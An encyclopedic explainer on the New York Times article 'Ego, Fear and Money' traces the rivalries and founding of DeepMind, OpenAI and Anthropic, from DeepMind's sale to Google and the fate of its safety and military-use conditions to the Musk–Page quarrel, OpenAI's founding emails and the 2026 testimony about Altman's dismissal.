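# "Ego, Fear and Money": the New York Times history of the rivalries behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

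## What does the New York Times article say, and how was it reported?

*Ego, Fear and Money: How the A.I. Fuse Was Lit* is a history of the modern artificial intelligence industry that The New York Times published on 3 December 2023, as the first article in a series. The technology reporters Cade Metz, Karen Weise, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac follow a small circle of founders and investors from 2010 to early 2023. The article mostly covers three companies: DeepMind, a London laboratory that sold itself to Google; OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in 2015 and which later made the chatbot ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers set up in 2021. DeepMind and OpenAI both aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Many of the founders also thought such a machine might threaten humanity, and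 the article tries to explain how they came to race each other to build it.

### The board crisis of November 2023

A crisis at OpenAI two weeks earlier prompted the article. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board could dismiss him because it was a nonprofit board that controlled the business, and its independent directors held no shares and had a duty to see that AGI benefited humanity. After investors put pressure on the board and employees threatened to leave with Altman, the directors reinstated him five days later.

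Former directors explained Altman's dismissal more fully in April and May 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit against Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that there had been no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist when Altman was dismissed, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to RTÉ, he had spent about a year gathering the evidence. Sutskever said he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being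 destroyed.

Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, complained in recorded testimony that he told two people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Isaac, one of the article's four authors, was posting live reports of the trial. In a post reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026), a lawyer asks Murati whether Altman was candid with her by the autumn of 2023, and she answers "not always" after a very long pause. Altman denied the charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

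The jury found only that Musk had sued OpenAI too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, Michigan Public (2026) noted, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

In December 2023, Metz and colleagues described the board's motive differently, writing that the directors no longer trusted Altman to build AI that would benefit humanity. That account is compatible with the testimony but has a different emphasis. The witnesses under oath mostly described problems with management and honesty, and a board can lose faith in an executive over those without any dispute about how dangerous the technology is.

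### The story in the article's order

Metz and colleagues begin their account in July 2015, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, where Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued over whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with Altman, who was running a technology incubator, and that dinner led to the creation of OpenAI.

The article then goes back to 2010, when Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was looking for money to start DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and a third colleague. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and a leader among people who worried about AI, introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million. Musk invested later, after Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could follow humans to Mars.

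In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise everyday objects. A neural network is a program that learns by finding patterns in large amounts of data. Google hired all three for $44 million after an auction. Hassabis concluded that he could not stay independent while large companies were buying up researchers, and Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, on conditions that included an outside ethics board. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had also wanted DeepMind, hired the French scientist Yann LeCun to run Facebook's own laboratory.

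The ethics board met once, in August 2015. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2017, the founders tried to break away from Google and failed.

Musk and Altman, meanwhile, had hired Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, away from Google for OpenAI. Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in late 2017, then left in early 2018 and withdrew his funding. Altman turned to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and the two companies closed a $1 billion deal in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models (neural networks that learn to write from enormous quantities of text), disliked the commercial direction. He was one of about 15 people who created Anthropic in 2021.

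The last episode is about Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. After Microsoft had put another $2 billion into OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to dinner at Gates's house outside Seattle. Gates told them he doubted that large language models could work, and that he would stay sceptical until one did something that required critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology test, which American high-school students take for college credit.

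They came back five months later, on 24 August 2022, with an unreleased model called GPT-4 and with Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal at an international biology Olympiad. As Nadella and other Microsoft executives watched, Brockman gave the model a multiple-choice test in advanced biology, and Voss marked the answers. On the first question, about polar molecules, GPT-4 chose the right answer and explained its choice, which Brockman said nobody had trained it to do. It got 59 of the 60 questions right. Gates thought this was as revolutionary as the first graphical user interface, which he had been shown in 1980.

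OpenAI staff ran and graded the test in front of the company's main investor, and the article mentions no outside check. The account is still useful for understanding what persuaded the people in the room. By October, Microsoft was adding the technology to its Bing search engine and other services, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard, but most observers thought Google had lost the race. Three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's shares were down 11 percent.

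### Two claims to test

Under the anecdotes lies an argument, which the article's subheading gives in two sentences, and each of them makes a separate claim.

One claim Metz and colleagues make is that the people most worried about AI decided to build it because they believed that they alone could keep it safe. They call this a "brain-stretching paradox". They also quote Suleyman, who did not accept that it was a paradox, because the benefits were huge and the aim was to reduce the harms without stopping the work. Testing the claim requires knowing what the founders said privately at the time, and whether money or ambition would also explain their choices.

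The other is about distrust. Weise and Metz put it most plainly in *The Race to Dominate A.I.* (2023), a Times newsletter of 8 December: the disputes led people to split off and form new laboratories, and "each schism created more competition", which made all of them go faster. Altman offered the reporters a similar thought, comparing the field to religious sects, where the closest people have the bitterest fights. (A blog post of 3 December, the day the article appeared, *Cage Match in the Valley 1* (2023), called this a "Girardian point", after René Girard, the theorist who traced rivalry to people wanting the same things.)

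This second claim is harder to establish because it depends on how fast the laboratories would have moved if everyone had got along. The article also contains a rival explanation, which is commercial competition. In 2012, three years before the Napa party, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were already bidding tens of millions of dollars for Hinton and his students, without a quarrel to motivate them.

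### How the authors reported it

Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two guests from Musk's party. The people they quote by name include Hassabis, Suleyman, Hinton, Altman and Brockman. Many others are anonymous, and the article usually gives the number of sources for claims about private or disputed matters.

| Episode | Basis the authors give |
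|---|---|
| Baidu's $12 million offer to Hinton and his students | Three people familiar with the offer |
| The early bids in the auction | Documents detailing the auction |
| Google's and Facebook's pursuit of DeepMind | Three people familiar with the matter |
| The ethics board's meeting | Three people familiar with the meeting |
| The DeepMind founders' attempt to leave Google | None |
| Musk's plan to take over OpenAI | Four people familiar with the matter |
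| Musk's announcement to staff that he was leaving | Three people who attended |
| An attempt by Amodei and others to have Altman removed | Five people familiar with the matter; Anthropic denies it |

If four or five people describe the same event, it is unlikely that one of them made it up or that a reporter misheard. But "familiar with the matter" covers both people who were in the room and people who heard about it afterwards, and of the episodes above, only Musk's announcement is explicitly attributed to people who were there. Readers also cannot tell whether five sources are independent witnesses or allies on one side of a quarrel. The method is most reliable for establishing whether a meeting took place, who came and how much money was on offer. It is less reliable for exact words, which the guests at Napa had to recall after eight years, and least reliable for motive, which both of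 the article's main claims are partly about.

The accusation in the last row of the table comes from five unnamed people. Anthropic's spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, flatly denied any such attempt, but she spoke for a company with an interest in the answer. The number of sources on each side doesn't settle who is right. The version that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette printed on 10 December, *Ego, fear and money*, keeps the accusation but cuts Anthropic's denial. It also keeps the place and date of the ethics board's meeting but leaves out who else attended, what they argued about and that the board never met again.

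Some of the material was probably not new in 2023. Metz had published a book, *Genius Makers*, in 2021, after spending five years on the subject, according to *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021). The publisher's description, reprinted by the bookseller Martinus, lists a 64-year-old professor with a bad back, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy, and an arms race among Google, Facebook and OpenAI. The first half of the article covers the same people and story. The Gates demonstration and ChatGPT came after the book, so that part must rest on later reporting. It is impossible to tell how much of the rest does too, since the article mentions the book only in Metz's biographical note. The emphasis on character also comes from Metz. In an interview summarised in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he maintains that nobody can understand AI without understanding the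 personalities and rivalries of its creators.

### The rest of the series and its critics

The Times followed the article with several others, and later that month it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The most substantial follow-up, by the same four reporters, was *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), on Google's reaction to ChatGPT. It opens on a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022, when Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, tells four employees to redo their slides for a meeting on product safety because the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately.

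OpenAI had not foreseen any of this. Brockman expected ChatGPT to get no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a passage reproduced in the blog post *Cage Match in the Valley 2* (2023), but more than a million people used it within five days. In this account, Google hurried because a popular product threatened its business. Distrust among the founders explains Google's hurry only indirectly, and only if it explains why OpenAI existed.

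Another companion piece, by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, covered regulation. They found, as Weise and Metz summarise it, that lawmakers' proposals quickly became obsolete. The European Union's "future proof" rules, drafted in 2021, did not anticipate the advances behind ChatGPT.

A shorter companion article, J. Edward Moreno's *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement*, drew the loudest criticism. It listed twelve people, all of them men, as VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* pointed out. The most conspicuous omission was Li, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of AI at Google. Lifeboat's *AI experts are roasting the NYT list of ‘who’s who’ in AI* (2023) quoted a post in which the journalist Kara Swisher wrote to the paper, "You could come up with no women." TechCrunch's *The women in AI making a difference* cited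 the Times's coverage to introduce a series of interviews, and Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* (2025) responded to the list more than a year after it appeared.

The complaint is accurate, though the article's four reporters did not write the list. The article itself names only four women: Musk's wife at the time, Anthropic's spokeswoman, Voss, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher quoted from a blog post. It does not mention Li.

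Another objection is that the article treats two communities as one. It describes Yudkowsky as a leader among people who called themselves "Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", as if one group had changed its name. The Rationalists grew out of blogs about errors in human reasoning. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces them to the comments section of the blog Overcoming Bias and to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), their movement began with two small Oxford nonprofits: Giving What We Can, which from 2009 asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gave career advice. The two communities overlap heavily, and both took the danger of advanced AI seriously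 early on, but a person can belong to only one.

Others also blurred the distinction between them. In November 2023, Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observed that "effective altruists" was becoming a synonym for advocates of AI safety in general. An earlier Times article, from June 2023, had referred to one community "called rationalists or effective altruists", and the LessWrong user who quoted it in *EY in the New York Times* (2023) thought the article was good. Relations with Metz were worse. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised Metz's profile of a Rationalist blogger for calling the group's thinking "cold" and for putting scare quotes around "Bayesian reasoning", which means revising beliefs by the rules of probability.

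The merger matters to the argument about fear because it lets the article draw a single line from Yudkowsky at Thiel's party in 2010 to Amodei's departure from OpenAI a decade later, and refer to Anthropic's staff simply as "the effective altruists". Amodei did have ties to that movement, but the label presupposes that its ideas, or Yudkowsky's, motivated him and his colleagues, which those ties alone don't establish.

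## How was DeepMind sold to Google, and what became of its safety conditions?

DeepMind found its first large investor, Thiel, through Yudkowsky's circle. One of Hassabis's two co-founders had met Yudkowsky years before, and the three founders got speaking slots at Yudkowsky's annual conference on the singularity, the moment in science fiction when humans lose control of intelligent machines. Thiel had helped fund the conference's start, and its speakers were all invited to his party in San Francisco.

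Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at the party he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths, instead of asking for money. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to pitch, and he and his firm invested the £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders "wholeheartedly believed" that understanding the risks made them uniquely fit to protect the world. Founders have a strong incentive to remember their motives that way, so their later sacrifices for safety are better evidence of those motives than their own accounts.

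Musk invested about two years later, after lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria. *The control key* (2023), an extract from a book by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, describes the exchange about Mars a little differently from the article. In the extract, Musk lists the disasters that a Mars colony might survive, Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list, and Musk says nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing". In both versions, Musk invested because the company worried him and he wanted to see what it was doing.

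### The auction of Hinton and his students

In 2012, Baidu made the first offer for Hinton and his two students, at $12 million. Hinton turned it down, but the offer made him wonder what the three of them were worth. He was not especially driven by money, but he had a neurodivergent child and wanted financial security. After consulting lawyers, he decided to hold an auction during an AI conference at a casino hotel on Lake Tahoe.

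Hinton ran the auction from his room over two days, with his laptop on an upturned bin because his back made sitting painful. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part. DeepMind dropped out quickly as the others pushed the price to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft left when it passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Baidu and Google were still bidding when Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google.

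The bidding is the article's clearest example of money driving the competition without fear. The large companies had begun to think that neural networks would lead to machines that could see, hear, write and talk, and Page had given his head of engineering a nearly unlimited budget to hire the people who could build them. In this account, nobody bids to keep the technology out of dangerous hands, and the only bidder whose founders were worried about AI was the first to run out of money.

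Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction changed his mind. Google had just paid about twenty times as much for three people as Thiel had invested in DeepMind. Since DeepMind could not compete for Hinton, it would presumably struggle to keep its own researchers when the same bidders tried to hire them.

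### The sale

Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. The founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, which Google accepted.

The founders therefore turned down money for the sake of their conditions, which is good evidence that their fear was sincere. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more Facebook offered, and the Times article gives no figure. Google's resources were also attractive. Hal Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis spending much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would give DeepMind Google's cash and computing power but keep it a separate entity, "without losing control". He wanted those resources to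 reach AGI sooner, so the deal served his ambition as well as his caution.

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but would not say what it had paid, and reports of the price vary widely. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) excerpts a report by the technology site Re/code, which gave a price of $400 million and called the deal largely a way to acquire talent. Re/code's sources said that Page had led the deal himself. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, gives $500 million, Hodson $600 million, and Metz and colleagues $650 million. Some of the gap may come from confusing pounds with dollars, since £400 million was worth roughly $660 million at the time.

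Musk tried to stop the sale, which the article leaves out. According to Isaacson, as summarised by Thier, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell and told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He also tried to put together the financing to block the deal, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Isaacson places this after a quarrel between Musk and Page, which he dates to 2013, two years earlier than the article does.

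Musk may have helped bring about the sale. Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the cafeteria lunch. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby goes further in his history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, writing that Musk's boasting may have prompted Google's interest and that Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself but was rejected. In the Times article, a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games wins Page over, and both accounts could be true. If Mallaby is right, Musk objected to Page in particular controlling the technology, rather than to any one very rich man controlling it.

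### The ethics board's only meeting

The board first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page came with Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. Musk also attended, as did Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked with him at PayPal, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. The board was supposed to be independent, but three of the people present ran the company it was meant to oversee.

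DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned of an explosion of disinformation and predicted that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods as AI replaced huge numbers of jobs. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

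The board never met again, and Metz and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that Google didn't want to discuss DeepMind's plans in front of a competitor's funders, since Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI within four months. That is an inference from the dates, and it is only a partial explanation, because Google could have replaced the two men.

DeepMind's founders kept talking as if the board existed. In spring 2016 Hassabis told a magazine that DeepMind had an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that it would probably disclose their names "shortly" (quoted by the blogger pbokelly, 2016). The names were still secret that December, according to Nature World News (2016). When asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, Suleyman said he had put exactly that point to Page. He also said the risks the board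 had been created for were decades away.

That last remark points to a weakness in how the founders framed the condition. Google had no deadline for setting up oversight of AGI, so it could always wait until AGI was closer.

### The attempt to leave

The article covers the DeepMind founders' bid for independence in four sentences. In 2017 they tried to break away, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A reader would conclude that Google bought them off immediately.

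DeepMind and Google negotiated for years. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises Parmy Olson's May 2021 Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's managers had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

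DeepMind was in a poor position to bargain. The Verge Today's *Deepmind google independence tensions negotiations wsj report* points out that Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted some return. DeepMind also needed ever more computing power, which Google supplied, so it couldn't easily leave.

Google has since drawn DeepMind closer. In April 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California and reports to Pichai, took over day-to-day control, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing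 some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). The company that builds the models therefore also decides whether they are safe to release, an arrangement the founders had wanted to prevent.

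### The ban on military use

Hassabis has described the other condition as covering any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes those words alongside two later promises, both from 2018. DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people.

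The 2018 promises allowed much military work, provided it involved neither weapons nor unlawful spying, whereas the original condition of sale allowed none. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling AI services to armed forces, and DeepMind staff signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts, as The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts* reported. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* says that these sales included DeepMind's AI and that customers included the armed forces of the United States and Israel. It also says that the pledge Hassabis extracted at the sale "is no more".

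On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any use had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Google itself now judges whether a weapons or surveillance use meets that standard, instead of being bound by a ban.

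In the Pentagon deal of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. TokenFeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached* relays a report by The Information, based on a single anonymous source, that the contract contains limits. Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But those limits are not legally enforceable, and Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Winsome Marketing's *Google Signed a Pentagon AI Deal* adds that Google must also help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, though the company called the agreement "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

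Only hours before Google signed, more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had sent Hassabis 25 pages of alternative contract language. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied, and Turner left in June. London staff began a union drive in May, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's American and Israeli military contracts. She told colleagues she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

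In a passage Turner quotes, Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work whether or not the parties trusted each other. He said he later stopped relying on formal guarantees and decided to build real trust and take part in discussions when safety questions came up. Turner objects that Hassabis's involvement did not produce a single binding provision in the Pentagon contract. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, though outsiders can't check this.

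Google controlled the enforcement of DeepMind's safety conditions, so their strength depended largely on how much Google would lose by breaking them. The risk to Google came mainly from its staff. Fear of losing staff probably explains the 2017 pay rises, and staff anger led to the 2018 principles. By 2026 staff had less leverage. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner explains that he had calculated Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten people it could not easily replace were ready to leave. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

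An independent DeepMind might not have kept its ban either. OpenAI, which had no parent company, signed a similar agreement. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

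## Did the quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page lead to OpenAI?

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade when they fell out over AI. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Silicon Valley, and Page said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to Fortune (2023). Musk testified in April 2026 that this falling-out led to OpenAI: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

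Metz and colleagues imply much the same by going straight from the quarrel at Musk's birthday party to his dinner with Altman, and they add that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. But in 2024 the two sides in Musk's lawsuit released emails showing that Altman had proposed the laboratory, and Musk had agreed, before the party.

### The argument at the party

In the article, Musk and Page sit down by a firepit after dinner, and some of the more than 30 guests gather to listen. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, says in a whisper that humans will merge with machines. He adds that many kinds of intelligence will one day compete for resources, and the best will win. Musk replies that the machines will then destroy humanity. Page calls him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk later called that insult "the last straw".

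The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was a guest at the same party, describes it in *Life 3.0* and dates it to 18 July 2015. He calls Page's position digital utopianism. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form.

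"Specieist" was therefore part of an argument as well as an insult. Page was accusing Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. The accusation has force if digital minds can have experiences that matter. But Page had told Tegmark over dinner that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. It is hard to see how he could set that question aside, because preferring a human to a machine that feels nothing isn't obviously a prejudice.

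Musk kept pressing Page on why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page could have been wrong about that even if he was right about the moral standing of silicon minds. Tegmark does not report Page's answer.

Page had fears of his own, which Metz and colleagues leave out. His main concerns, in Tegmark's account, were that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia, or would cause a military takeover of AI that went against Google's slogan, "Don't be evil". So he thought people like Musk might make the future worse by raising the alarm. Without this, Page comes across in the article as an optimist who had not thought about danger, when in fact both men were worried about who would end up controlling the technology. (Google's Pentagon contract of 2026 required no takeover.)

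The two accounts also differ on how the word came up. Tegmark writes that Page accused Musk of being specieist "at times" during a long and spirited debate, and he doesn't describe a final insult or a broken friendship. He published his account two years after the party, while the guests who spoke to the Times were recalling it after eight. Tegmark had reason to favour Musk, who had pledged to fund the research programme of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for safe AI. Yet he portrays Page more sympathetically.

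Isaacson dates a similar quarrel to 2013, and in his version Musk answers that he is pro-human. Isaacson may have got the year wrong, or the two men may have had the same argument more than once. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him late into the night about AI safety, which makes repeated arguments more likely. Neither Tegmark's account of the party nor the Times article includes Page's recollection of it, so the claim that the insult ended the friendship rests on Musk's word.

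### What Altman and Musk had already agreed

On 25 May 2015, almost eight weeks before the party, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the incubator he ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

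Altman sent Musk a detailed plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would begin with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious: Musk, Altman, Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would reduce the conflict of interest. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

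The party was 24 days later, so Page's remark there cannot have given Altman the idea or Musk his first reason to support it. Metz and colleagues could not have known this from the emails, which were still private when they published.

But Musk's three words committed him to very little. Altman had asked him to help govern the laboratory and perhaps visit once a month, but had not asked him for money. By December Musk was describing recruitment for OpenAI as his "absolute top priority 24/7". The party may have helped turn a polite yes into a serious commitment, but so may the progress of the project, which had a team by then. The emails released in 2024 include none between 24 June and 20 November, so they don't show whether the party had any effect.

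Musk's claim is stronger if it means that he and Page had disagreed for years and the party was only the last straw, as his own phrase implies. He had already tried to stop Page from buying DeepMind, and in January 2015 he pledged the money for AI safety research at a conference Tegmark's institute organised in Puerto Rico. This version fits all the dates, and long-standing distrust of Page probably explains why Musk agreed to Altman's plan so readily. It explains less about why Altman proposed the plan, since the reason he gave was that Google might get there first, not Page's beliefs about digital life.

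Musk also had an interest in telling this story in court. He was accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity founded for the good of humanity, and it helped his case to say he had founded it after being insulted for taking humanity's side. But he did not invent the insult for the trial, since Tegmark had put the word in print in 2017 and Musk was calling it the last straw before he sued in 2024.

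### Competing with DeepMind

The founders were unsure at first what kind of organisation they were creating. According to the article, Musk initially wanted a nonprofit, but on 20 November 2015 he emailed Altman that the structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published the email during the lawsuit to show that he had doubted the nonprofit from the start.

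Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the discussion towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. Musk liked the draft but wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and should announce a $1 billion commitment. He promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. Judging by this exchange, he based the figure on what competitors were spending rather than on what the research would cost.

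According to Roytburg, Musk had given at least $38 million by the time he left, less than 4 percent of the sum he had offered to guarantee. The article says OpenAI had the backing of "hundreds of millions of dollars" from Musk and other funders. If that meant money paid by the time Musk left, the others would have had to give at least about $160 million. This seems unlikely, because in September 2017 Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions in donations. The figure probably includes pledges. The version of the article printed in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette omits the phrase.

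OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project, and that its people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. Although this was hearsay, the founders responded the day after the launch by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asking each member to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

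Even with the rise, some of the team could have earned far more elsewhere. Brockman reported that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Although the researchers also received a little Y Combinator stock, their acceptance of lower pay is good evidence that most had not come for the money. But rivalry made them more expensive to hire, and it made Musk more willing to pay. When Brockman asked him in February 2016 how far to go in making offers, Musk answered that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

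Musk wrote in the same email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. Three days earlier he had estimated that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. He wanted OpenAI to work urgently and achieve something significant within six to nine months. Metz and colleagues are right that distrust made at least one laboratory hurry. But Musk's colleagues later remembered him fearing that Hassabis, who had first warned him about AI, might become a dictator, not Page.

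Some people warned the founders early on that their plan might be dangerous. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone whose name the court blacked out. The writer had noticed Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews, and objected that it would not solve every safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to a post on the Rationalist blog Slate Star Codex called "Should AI Be Open?".

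Sutskever answered within the hour. He took the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He accepted this reasoning and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

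Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately agreed that the openness they were advertising was temporary. In March, however, Musk approved Brockman's proposal to tell Wired magazine that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. Brockman's statement did not mention recruitment. Sutskever's reply addressed only half of the objection, because secrecy doesn't help if the danger comes from adding another competitor to a race.

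### Musk's bid for control

By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power. In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might require less than $10 billion of hardware, still far more than anyone was donating.

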